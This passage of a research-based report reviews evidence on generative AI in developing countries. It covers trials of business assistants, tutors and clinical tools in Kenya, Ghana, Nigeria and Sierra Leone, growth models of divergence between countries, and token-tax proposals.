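A trial shows much less about what would happen if everyone had the tool. Suppose ten of a city's 1,000 food stalls get an AI assistant, and each raises its sales by 15 percent by winning customers from the other 990, which lose only about 0.15 percent each. A trial would find a gain of about 15 percent. If all 1,000 stalls had the assistant, none could win customers from stalls without it, and total sales might not rise at all. Widespread use could also change wages or lower prices, and lower prices would help customers at the sellers' expense. Researchers therefore can't add up the results of trials to get AI's effect on national income.

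### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI advice raises small businesses' earnings. In 2023 they recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and nine in ten made about $15 to $340 a month in profit. The typical owner was 26, with a college degree and a year in business, so the sample was younger and better educated than Kenyan traders in general.

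The researchers randomly selected 322 of the owners to receive an assistant on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 received a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned using. The researchers had instructed the assistant to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to Kenya. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it might suggest forming a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of looking for venture capital. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times and combined their revenues and profits into a single index.

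On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (a twentieth of the typical variation between businesses), with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. But businesses that had been in the top half before the trial did about 15 percent better with the assistant than similar businesses without it, while those in the bottom half did about 8 percent worse. The version later published in a journal, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent for the bottom half.

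The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues adjust for testing several hypotheses at once. The adjusted p-value, which is low when chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, is 0.02 for the loss among weaker businesses and 0.09 for the gain among stronger ones. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

To find out why the effects differed, the researchers analysed 4,810 messages to the assistant and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they followed different suggestions. Among the weaker owners, about 51 percent of those with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39 percent of those without it. Stronger owners described changes that suited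 their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers looked for it after seeing the results. Two months may also be too short to judge a price cut that loses money at first but brings in regular customers later. The owners lived all over Kenya, so the stronger businesses probably did not take customers from the weaker ones in the trial, though they may have taken some from businesses outside it. Otis and colleagues add that if AI became common in Kenya, it could increase price competition and reduce profits, or spread good practices between businesses.

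### Does AI help the people who are behind?

Earlier studies of customer-support agents, business writing and consulting had found the opposite. Otis and colleagues note that AI helped the least productive workers most in these studies, which narrowed the gap between them and their more productive peers. If this were true generally, AI might help most in countries where skilled workers are scarce.

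The difference may be how much the user has to decide. A customer-support agent has one question to answer, and the AI proposes a reply, whereas a business owner has to choose what to ask, which suggestions to follow and how to carry them out. Suppose an assistant gives a shopkeeper ten suggestions. Three would each raise profit by 5 percent, and the other seven would each lower it by 2 percent. A shopkeeper who picks the three good ones gains 15 percent, but one who picks three bad ones loses 6 percent. If all ten were good, any three would raise profit by 15 percent, and shopkeepers with the fewest good ideas of their own would probably benefit most.

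In a study that the World Bank describes, health workers in Nigeria found an AI tool's feedback helpful but were also not good at telling its good advice from its bad advice. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites two studies of what happens when people stop using AI. In one, adults with less education kept some of their improvement. In the other, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

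AI therefore seems more likely to narrow the gap between less skilled and more skilled workers when the task is limited in scope and most of the AI's suggestions are safe to follow. Call-centre work fits these conditions better than running a market stall or a small farm, as a large share of people in poorer countries do. A newer assistant that analysed a shop's accounts before giving advice might filter out harmful suggestions, but researchers would need another trial to find out.

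### Tutors and classroom tools

Rori is a maths tutor that pupils message on WhatsApp using a basic phone. Rising Academies, a school network, wrote more than 500 short lessons for it, and language models interpret what pupils type. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori at 11 of the network's schools in Ghana between February and August 2023. They randomly assigned five schools to use it for an hour a week during study periods and six to carry on as usual. On a 35-question test, pupils with Rori improved by an average of 5.1 correct answers, and the others by 2.1. The difference equals 0.36 standard deviations. Adding a pupil costs about $5 a year.

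The result is promising but uncertain. Pupils who used Rori also spent an extra hour a week on maths, and they might have made some of the gain by spending that hour on ordinary worksheets. Of the 637 pupils who took the first test, 160 missed the second. The share was 30 percent in the Rori group and 20 percent among the others. If the Rori pupils who missed the second test were those who would have improved least, the estimate is too high.

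The small number of schools adds more uncertainty. The researchers assigned whole schools but tested the difference as if they had assigned each pupil separately. Pupils at the same school share teachers and circumstances, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pupils. A standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ measures how alike they are. There were about 43 pupils per school, and AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), the public plan for a follow-up trial, gives a ρ of 0.09 for pupils' scores at the start of the first one. If improvements are equally alike, the correction is 4.8, and the margin of error around the gain of three questions runs from about zero to six.

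Staff had monitored the first trial closely, and most schools would not get such attention, so the follow-up pilot included government schools and other low-cost private schools. It had only 17 schools and could reliably detect only an effect of at least 0.49 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect in the first trial. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes plans for a trial with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils. Anthropic reports that Rori has already reached more than 150,000 students in Africa, though this figure measures use rather than learning.

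In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) evaluated after-school English classes in which teachers guided pupils' use of Microsoft Copilot. The World Bank, which published the study, reports a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on a combined test score and 0.21 on the third-term school examination. The examination result is probably the better guide to progress at school, because researchers tend to design their own tests around what a programme teaches. Teachers' time accounts for a larger share of the cost than it does with Rori, which pupils mostly use on their own.

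Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a more recent trial in Sierra Leone, which covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in late 2025. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils to a device. Teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a range of uncertainty from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside company to write and run the pupils' tests.

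Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The effect rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in starting score. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some pupils back. The tool raised the average but widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils, much as the business assistant in Kenya did between firms.

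The average effect across trials is smaller than these three results suggest. A review that the World Bank cites combines 17 estimates from six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. It finds an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations. The Bank warns that even this may be too high, because there are few studies and disappointing pilots are less likely to be published.

How students use AI also affects what they learn. In Türkiye, high school students practised maths with GPT-4 and did better while they had it. When they lost access, those who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had never had AI, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this. Contractor and Reyes found a similar difference among 211 American undergraduates. Students who asked AI to explain things still had an advantage a week later, while those who had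 it write their essays did not.

In a field experiment in Brazil, AI software marked students' essays and gave feedback, which left teachers more time to discuss structure and argument with the class. The students did better on a college entrance exam.

### How a test score becomes "years of learning"

Reports on such trials often convert standard deviations into years of schooling:

years of learning = effect size ÷ what pupils normally gain in a year

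The World Bank assumes that one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years of learning in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that pupils there normally gain about 0.21 standard deviations a year. The table uses this rate and a rate of 0.40 for a hypothetical school system where pupils learn almost twice as fast.

| Result | Effect size | Years at 0.21 a year | Years at 0.40 a year |
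|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| After-school classes, Nigeria, combined score | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| After-school classes, Nigeria, school examination | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average of the World Bank's review | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Google and Fab AI estimate that eight weeks of lessons with Gemini can equal 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress. The same improvement equals more years where pupils learn less in each year of school. Pupils in the study improved on a maths test by as much as pupils in poorer countries typically do in more than a year, but they did not cover a year and a half of the curriculum, and a year of school also teaches other subjects.

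The size of a standard deviation also depends on who takes the test. Henkel and colleagues gave the same questions to pupils from several grades, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 8 questions. In a single grade with a standard deviation of 5, the same gain of three questions would be 0.6 standard deviations, or 2.8 years instead of 1.7 at the World Bank's rate.

Even a real gain of one "year" can be small compared with how far behind pupils are. *How to Build a Reader*, a study of a reading programme, reports that the average education programme raises reading scores by 0.20 standard deviations. Governments would have to repeat such a programme more than 15 times to bring African reading scores up to the level of rich countries.

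### AI support in clinics

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care that doctors provide in richer countries. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check the officers' work. It sends an officer's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem it finds is.

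In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors in care do not always lead to better health outcomes, since many people recover from a mild infection whatever the treatment.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025, and analysed data on 9,347 patients. A panel of Kenyan physicians judged the notes of officers with the tool to be better, and the odds that the panel considered a treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher with the tool. But the researchers detected no improvement in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high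 blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not cleared up. It affected 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the tool.

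The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. A co-author told NPR, in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), that researchers would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, roughly 15 times as many as in this trial. A small benefit could still be worth paying for. The model costs 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, excluding computers, training and maintenance. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, so each failure avoided would cost $8 on that basis. Average spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient.

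Officers often did not act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses to serious problems and rated 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 72 percent. Penda's clinics already had digital records and regular audits. A rural clinic with weaker care would have more room to improve, but might lack the computers and reliable internet that the tool needs.

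### Eye screening, forecasts and aid

AI that reads medical images is more mature than chatbots that advise health workers, although most results still measure how care is delivered rather than patients' health. The World Bank reports that clinics in Bangladesh with an AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease screened 39.5 percent more patients a day. More screening prevents blindness only if the patients who need treatment then get it. In Rwanda, patients were 30 percent more likely to follow up on a referral when AI graded their eye images than when they had to wait for a human grader. The gain may come mostly from speed, in which case an eye specialist who answered at once might do as well.

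The value of a tool also depends on what it replaces. An assessment in India found that software for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays was more accurate than radiologists and cost less. At screening camps in Nigeria, adding such software to symptom checks found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

Good evidence on what AI tools have achieved in developing countries is scarce. Sautmann and Weinert (2026), whom the World Bank cites, found nearly 10,000 studies of health interventions that use AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and health workers in places with few resources, and only 17 of those measured its effect on health, quality of care or cost.

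In farming, the best evidence is about the value of forecasts rather than AI. A study in the Indian state of Telangana found that giving farmers monsoon forecasts brought benefits more than half as large as those from big irrigation schemes. The World Bank includes this result in its discussion of AI but does not say that AI made the forecasts. AI could bring similar benefits to more places, since a trained weather model may run on just a laptop, and Google already provides free AI flood forecasts in 80 countries. Farmers elsewhere would gain as much as those in Telangana only if their forecasts were as accurate, arrived before planting and concerned a decision they could change.

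AI has also failed in some uses. In Bangladesh, researchers tried to find the poorest households for a cash programme by applying machine learning to mobile phone records. The method identified 32 percent of the poor households, compared with 52 percent for a conventional survey of what people owned. Choosing households at random would have found 21 percent. Phone use was a poor guide to poverty there, and some poor households had no phone records.

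### Whose models these tools use

The main language tools in these trials all depend on American companies.

| Tool | Country | Model or service | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business assistant | Kenya | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| Rori | Ghana | Claude (current version) | Anthropic |
| After-school English classes | Nigeria | Copilot | Microsoft |
| Maths lessons | Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3 Pro | Google |
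| AI Consult | Kenya | GPT-4o | OpenAI |

Schools and clinics used these tools without their countries having to train a leading model, which supports the World Bank's advice to adopt and adapt AI first. Much of the adaptation was local. Penda connected AI Consult to its own patient records and instructed it to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines, and teachers in Sierra Leone wrote their own lessons. But none of these trials tested whether an open-weight model, or a small one that works offline, would have done as well.

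Suppliers also replace their models faster than researchers can test them. Gemini changed during the trial in Sierra Leone, and GPT-4o was already old when the Kenyan clinical trial was published in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions, so they treat their result as a benchmark for its time. A better model would not necessarily help a clinical officer who ignores a correct warning, or a shopkeeper who can't tell which suggestion suits the shop.

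## Growth models: whether AI widens or narrows the gap between countries

Economists estimate AI's effect on whole countries with growth models. These equations link a country's output to its workers, its capital (machines, buildings and software) and its total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of workers and capital. Unlike a trial, a model can account for changes in wages, prices and trade once everyone has the technology. But its results depend heavily on its assumptions, and economists have only a few years of data to check them against.

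### How catch-up can slow while every country gains

Poorer countries have two advantages that can help them grow faster than richer ones. Where machines are scarce, each new one adds more to output. For example, a farm gains more from its first tractor than from its fifth. Poorer countries can also copy methods that richer ones had to invent.

Neither advantage guarantees convergence. According to the World Bank (2026), one in four developing economies was still poorer in January 2026 than in 2019. In the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), Kose and Stamm estimate that developing economies' potential growth, the fastest rate they can sustain without raising inflation, will fall from 5.9 percent a year in the 2000s to 4.1 percent in the 2020s.

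The speed of catch-up depends on the difference between two growth rates. If a poorer country grows at rate p and a richer one at rate r, the ratio of their incomes halves in

years = ln 2 ÷ ln[(1 + p) ÷ (1 + r)]

If a poorer country grows by 5 percent a year and a richer one by 2 percent, the ratio of the richer country's income to the poorer one's halves in 24 years. If AI adds one percentage point to the poorer country's growth and two to the richer one's, both grow faster, but the ratio takes 36 years to halve.

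### A model in which machines replace workers

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an IMF working paper, models an advanced and a developing country that both produce goods with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", meaning any machines or software that can do a worker's job. The AI revolution is a rise in the robots' productivity. The only fundamental difference between the countries is that the advanced one has higher total factor productivity. Even so, the AI revolution makes the two countries' incomes diverge, through three channels.

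The first channel is robots' share in production. Higher productivity means higher wages, so firms in the advanced country have more reason to use robots from the start, and they gain more when robots improve. A standard formula for two inputs that can replace each other shows how this works:

spending on robots ÷ spending on wages = a × (w ÷ c)^(σ − 1)

Here w is the hourly wage, c is the cost of an hour of robot work, and a is a constant. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch from workers to robots when robots become cheaper relative to wages.

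Suppose a is 0.02, σ is 2, and an hour of robot work costs $1 everywhere. Wages are $10 an hour in the advanced country and $1 in the developing one. Robots then account for 17 percent of spending on work in the advanced country and 2 percent in the developing one. If the cost of robot work halves, the same work becomes 14 percent cheaper in the advanced country and 2 percent in the developing one, before wages adjust.

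If σ were equal to 1, the two countries would spend the same share on robots and save equally. If σ were below 1, the developing country would save more. The countries therefore diverge through this channel only if AI can easily replace workers.

Investment is the second channel. Better robots also make ordinary capital more valuable, most of all in the country that uses more robots. If investors can move money across borders, they move it from the developing country to the advanced one, and the developing country's GDP falls for a time. Alonso and colleagues call this movement "uphill". Recent investment only partly fits this pattern. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, data centres accounted for more than a fifth of foreign investment in entirely new projects in 2025. Advanced economies received the most, but Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were also among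 the top ten recipients.

The third channel is the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. In an extended version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers, who make much of what the developing country exports, so the price of those exports falls. If the price of shirts halves, a country that used to exchange 100 shirts for a computer now needs 200. Alonso and colleagues find that the developing country's GDP may then fall permanently.

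This last channel fits today's AI poorly, because language models can do more of an accountant's work than a tailor's. If accounting and design become cheaper while shirt prices stay the same, a country that exports shirts and imports services gains. Robots that could sew would reverse this effect.

In the basic model, the developing country has lower wages and uses fewer robots only because it is less productive, so it would gain as much as the advanced country if its productivity caught up. The World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020), which summarises the model, recommends raising productivity and improving workers' skills. The gap would also widen less if AI mostly helped workers instead of replacing them. The World Bank cites early evidence that workers' share of income falls in European regions with more AI innovation,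 which supports the model's assumption that AI replaces workers, but only for rich countries.

### The lost advantage of cheap labour

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy over the past half-century. They expect the technology to reduce the need for labour, which is what poorer countries have most of, and for natural resources, which many of them export. They also expect winner-take-all markets, in which a few firms, mostly in rich countries, earn most of the profit.

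Several East Asian countries began to grow rich by exporting goods made by low-paid workers. Suppose the labour in a jacket costs $2 in Bangladesh and $10 in the United States, and shipping costs $3. An American retailer saves $5 by importing it. If machines that cost the same in both countries take over 80 percent of the work, labour costs fall to $0.40 in Bangladesh and $2 in the United States. The saving on labour is then $1.60, less than the $3 shipping cost, so the retailer buys the jacket at home.

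AI also makes trade cheaper by translating, speeding up customs and helping small firms find foreign buyers. The World Bank cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040. Lower trade costs would help a Bangladeshi factory reach new customers, but would not restore its cost advantage if little of the work still needs people.

The effects would differ among developing countries. The World Bank expects small productivity gains and little change in export jobs in countries such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam, where farming or manufacturing employs many people. It thinks export jobs are more likely to grow in Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, where more of them are in services that AI can assist. Overall, it expects AI to reinforce the advantages countries already have in trade.

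### The case for catch-up

The argument for convergence is that AI could supply expertise that poorer countries lack. If software helps nurses treat patients who would otherwise need a doctor, it saves doctors some time in a country with plenty of them, while in a country with few doctors it allows some patients to get care they would not have had. The same reasoning applies to teachers, engineers and farm advisers.

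Late adopters can also use models that others have already paid to develop. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) cites M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that let people send, save and borrow money by mobile phone. It reached rural areas that had no bank branches, and other technology companies grew up around it. But M-Pesa is a single success chosen in hindsight, and using AI to reorganise a factory takes more skill than sending money by phone.

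In the World Bank's survey, firms in six developing countries expected AI to raise their output by 11 percent over three years with the same number of workers, compared with 7 percent for American firms. They were also less certain, expecting anywhere from 2 percent if AI develops slowly to 21 percent if it develops quickly, compared with 3 to 8 percent for American firms. The firms making these forecasts mostly use AI for simple tasks so far.

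According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Two months earlier, in June 2026, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warned that AI could widen the gap if those conditions were missing (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026). The two statements are consistent, but the optimistic one depends on improvements that many countries have not managed to make in decades.

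In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) distinguish two possible effects of AI. It could mainly help skilled workers and capable firms, or it could make new technology cheaper to learn and use throughout the economy. They emphasize countries below a threshold of human capital (education and skills), which have the most to gain if the second effect is stronger. The Kenyan business trial, in which only the stronger firms gained, fits the first effect better.

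### The IMF's projections

Cerutti and colleagues used the IMF's model of the world economy to project AI's effect on output over ten years. They first estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each region, using this formula:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × access × (exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness)

- Exposure is the share of workers in the half of occupations that overlap most with what AI can do.
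- Preparedness is an IMF index from 0 to 1 that covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- Access is 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it wants and 0.5 if restrictions halve its gain.

For services that people mostly buy locally, such as health care and retail, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Preparedness is 0.77 and 0.35, respectively. Multiplying the two gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so the productivity gain in these services is about a third as large in low-income countries. Preparedness accounts for more of the difference than exposure.

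The benchmark gain is very uncertain. Cerutti and colleagues compare two well-known estimates of how much AI will raise productivity over ten years, by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. Both multiply the same few quantities:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
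| Resulting gain in productivity | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The results are lower than the product of the three rows above them because labour is only part of total costs, an implied share of about 57 percent in both cases. None of the inputs differs more than threefold, but the results differ tenfold. Cerutti and colleagues chose values in between, with American productivity rising by 1.5 percent in a low scenario and 4.3 percent in a high one.

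The table shows the resulting gain in output after ten years, compared with a world without AI, if every region has full access to the technology.

| Region | High scenario | Low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
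| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The IMF classifies countries differently from the World Bank. Its low-income group includes Bangladesh, for example, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. China's gain is moderate because much of its economy is manufacturing, where fewer jobs overlap with AI. Cerutti and colleagues note that their estimate could be too low if AI also makes factory robots more productive.

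Every region gains, but the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. If restrictions halve access for developing countries other than China, their gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Raising each developing region's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group helps, but large differences remain.

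Consumers in poorer countries benefit from one modelled result. AI raises productivity in rich countries' education and health care, which makes these services cheaper there and lowers the real value of rich countries' currencies. The dollar falls most against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. People there can buy American goods more cheaply, but their exporters face stronger competition.

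The model assumes the differences in productivity gains between countries and calculates their consequences, so its results aren't evidence that AI helps prepared countries more. It also assumes there is no unemployment. The benchmark gains are based on research from before 2025, when AI could do much less than it can now.

### The World Bank's scenarios for 2026

The World Development Report extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries and found that productivity gains would be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two thirds of the difference to lower adoption and one third to lower exposure. This is encouraging for poorer countries, since governments can probably speed up adoption more easily than they can shift workers from farming to office jobs.

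The report also gives scenarios for growth in the 2020s. In the least optimistic one, AI raises growth in advanced economies from 1.2 to only 1.3 percent a year. The table shows the most optimistic scenario. Its last three rows apply the growth rates to total output, using the catch-up formula above.

| | Without AI | Most optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% |
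| Growth in developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Developing economies' lead | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Advanced economies' output after ten years (now = 100) | 113 | 142 |
| Developing economies' output after ten years (now = 100) | 149 | 161 |
| Years to halve the ratio of total output | about 25 | about 56 |

Developing economies would be about 8 percent richer after ten years than without AI, but they would take more than twice as long to halve the ratio. Their growth would also fall far short of the promised century's progress in a decade. At 4.1 percent a year, output grows about 56-fold in a century, while ten years at 4.9 percent raises it by 61 percent. The promise makes more sense for particular services, such as basic medical advice, than for income.

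The calculation uses total output, but populations grow faster in most poorer countries than in rich ones, so the gap in output per person closes more slowly. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* projects that output in low-income countries will grow by about 5.5 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, but that output per person will grow by only about 2.7 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. If the population of developing economies grew half a percentage point a year faster than that of advanced ones, the ratio of output per person between the two groups would take about 30 years to halve without AI and 93 years with it.

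Extending one decade's growth rates for half a century is also unrealistic. Poorer countries might adopt AI later and then grow faster, as many did with mobile phones. Large economies such as China and India dominate the average for developing economies, so it is a poor guide to Malawi's growth. The World Bank credits the scenarios to Kose and Stamm, who start AI's effect in 2026. For growth to average 3.6 percent over the whole 2020s, it would then have to be about 7 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, so 3.6 percent makes more sense as the growth rate once AI takes effect.

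The longer catch-up time also depends on how the scenario divides the gains. AI adds 2.4 percentage points to growth in advanced economies but only 0.8 in developing ones, which the World Bank says is because developing economies adopt AI less and already grow faster. In their own analysis, Kose and Stamm use the same productivity assumptions for both groups, which they call especially optimistic for developing economies. If AI added one point to growth in each group, the ratio would still halve in about 25 years. If it added the amounts in the IMF's high scenario for the United States and low-income countries, halving would take about 27 years.

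A gain of 2.4 points a year would also far exceed past experience. *Global Monthly July 2026* (Albert, Selcuk and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that electricity eventually added about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth in Europe, and information technology about 0.5 points in the United States. The median estimate for AI in the United States is 0.6 points a year over ten years. Gains of that size would slow catch-up much less.

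The World Bank considers it very likely that AI will increase inequality between countries. If AI spreads as the internet did, the share of people in developing countries who use it could rise more than tenfold in ten years, but the gap with high-income countries would widen from 24 to 46 percentage points.

### Where the profits go

When a business buys AI from abroad, part of the benefit leaves the country. Suppose AI helps Kenyan firms produce an extra $1 billion of goods and services a year, and they pay foreign suppliers $300 million for the AI. The AI is an import, so Kenya's GDP rises by only $700 million. If an American company supplied the service from its own data centre in Kenya, more of the $300 million would count toward Kenya's GDP, but the company's profit would belong to its American owners, so it would not count toward Kenya's GNI.

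The IMF's model includes trade but not foreign ownership, so it leaves out the second kind of outflow. It also assumes that imported AI-intensive goods and services are priced at most 5 percent above cost, compared with 25 percent for domestic ones. If a few foreign suppliers could charge much more, developing countries would gain less than the model projects.

Growth models also tend to leave out remittances, which expose some countries, such as Tajikistan, to AI's effects abroad. Murugan and colleagues report that remittances equal about 25 percent of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80 percent of them come from the United States.

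Governments may find it hard to tax the profits of foreign AI suppliers. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe how multinational companies transfer ownership of software and other digital assets to branches in low-tax countries and record their profits there. Suppose a supplier makes $90 million in profit on $300 million of sales in Kenya. At a tax rate of 25 percent, Kenya would lose $22.5 million in revenue if the supplier recorded that profit in another country.

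Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which a government would charge where customers use AI, regardless of where the supplier runs the model. With a tax of 10 percent, a supplier that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents, even if it reports no profit. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. If it couldn't verify the number, it would use a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system itself.

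The proposal has several difficulties, some of which Irwin and colleagues discuss:

- A tax could discourage innovation. To limit this, they would exempt AI services that one business sells to another, but the exemption would also leave out many of the payments in the Kenyan example.
- Countries with powerful AI industries could block the tax. A small country would have little bargaining power if a supplier threatened to leave.
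- People use more of a service as it becomes more efficient, an effect known as Jevons' paradox. This is a bigger problem for a tax meant to limit use than for one meant to raise revenue.
- A tax on computing operations might work better, since the number of tokens varies between models and languages. But the operations often take place abroad, where the customer's government can't easily count them.
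- Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax.

The tax would also make AI more expensive in countries where adoption is already low. Falling prices would offset a 10 percent charge in about two weeks if they fall 13-fold a year, or in about ten weeks if they fall by 40 percent a year. Speakers of languages that need more tokens would pay more tax for the same content, unless governments set lower rates for those languages, as Irwin and colleagues suggest.

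A government could also tax those who gain from AI at home and spend the money on people who lose work. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that redistribution can help, though it reduces efficiency by an amount that depends on a country's finances and the age of its population. But if a country imports its AI, its government may be unable to tax some of the largest gains, and so unable to redistribute them.

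### If AI advances much faster

Most of these projections treat AI as a one-time improvement in productivity that takes about a decade. They largely leave out the possibilities that AI speeds up invention and that robots become able to do most physical work. Even Kose and Stamm's most ambitious scenario only repeats the fastest ten-year productivity growth on record, worldwide. It would make the 2030s the strongest decade for growth since the 1970s. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP range from 1 to 45 percent.

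The World Bank models one part of faster AI progress, the spread of AI to routine manual work. More than half of jobs in developing countries would then be exposed to AI by 2035, compared with a quarter under moderate progress. Farms and factories could become much more productive, but poorer countries would lose the protection that manual work gives them now.

The model by Alonso and colleagues suggests that if AI could do almost any job, employers would pay a person no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If that cost fell below the pay of a Bangladeshi garment worker, low wages would no longer attract factories, and a country's income would depend mainly on its capital, land and minerals. Goods and services would also become much cheaper, so people could still be better off if they had some income from ownership, taxes or transfers.

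Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, describe three possible futures for poorer regions if AI could do most scientific, economic and administrative work. In the best one, people everywhere get expert medical care, teaching and advice at low cost, and where they live no longer matters much. In the worst, the world economy no longer needs poorer countries' workers. Lechuga López and Lara think an outcome between these two is most likely, with large gains for people who are already well off.

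Lechuga López and Lara are most concerned about exclusion that could begin before machines replace many workers. If AI systems decide who gets loans, insurance and contracts, they may favour people with extensive digital records. A market trader who keeps no accounts might be refused a loan, and would then find it harder to build the record needed for the next application. Lechuga López and Lara offer no growth model or estimate of how likely this is. AI could also have the opposite effect, because it can assess people whom banks used to turn away, for example from records of their mobile phone use.

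## Policy records: shared computing, local models and imported AI

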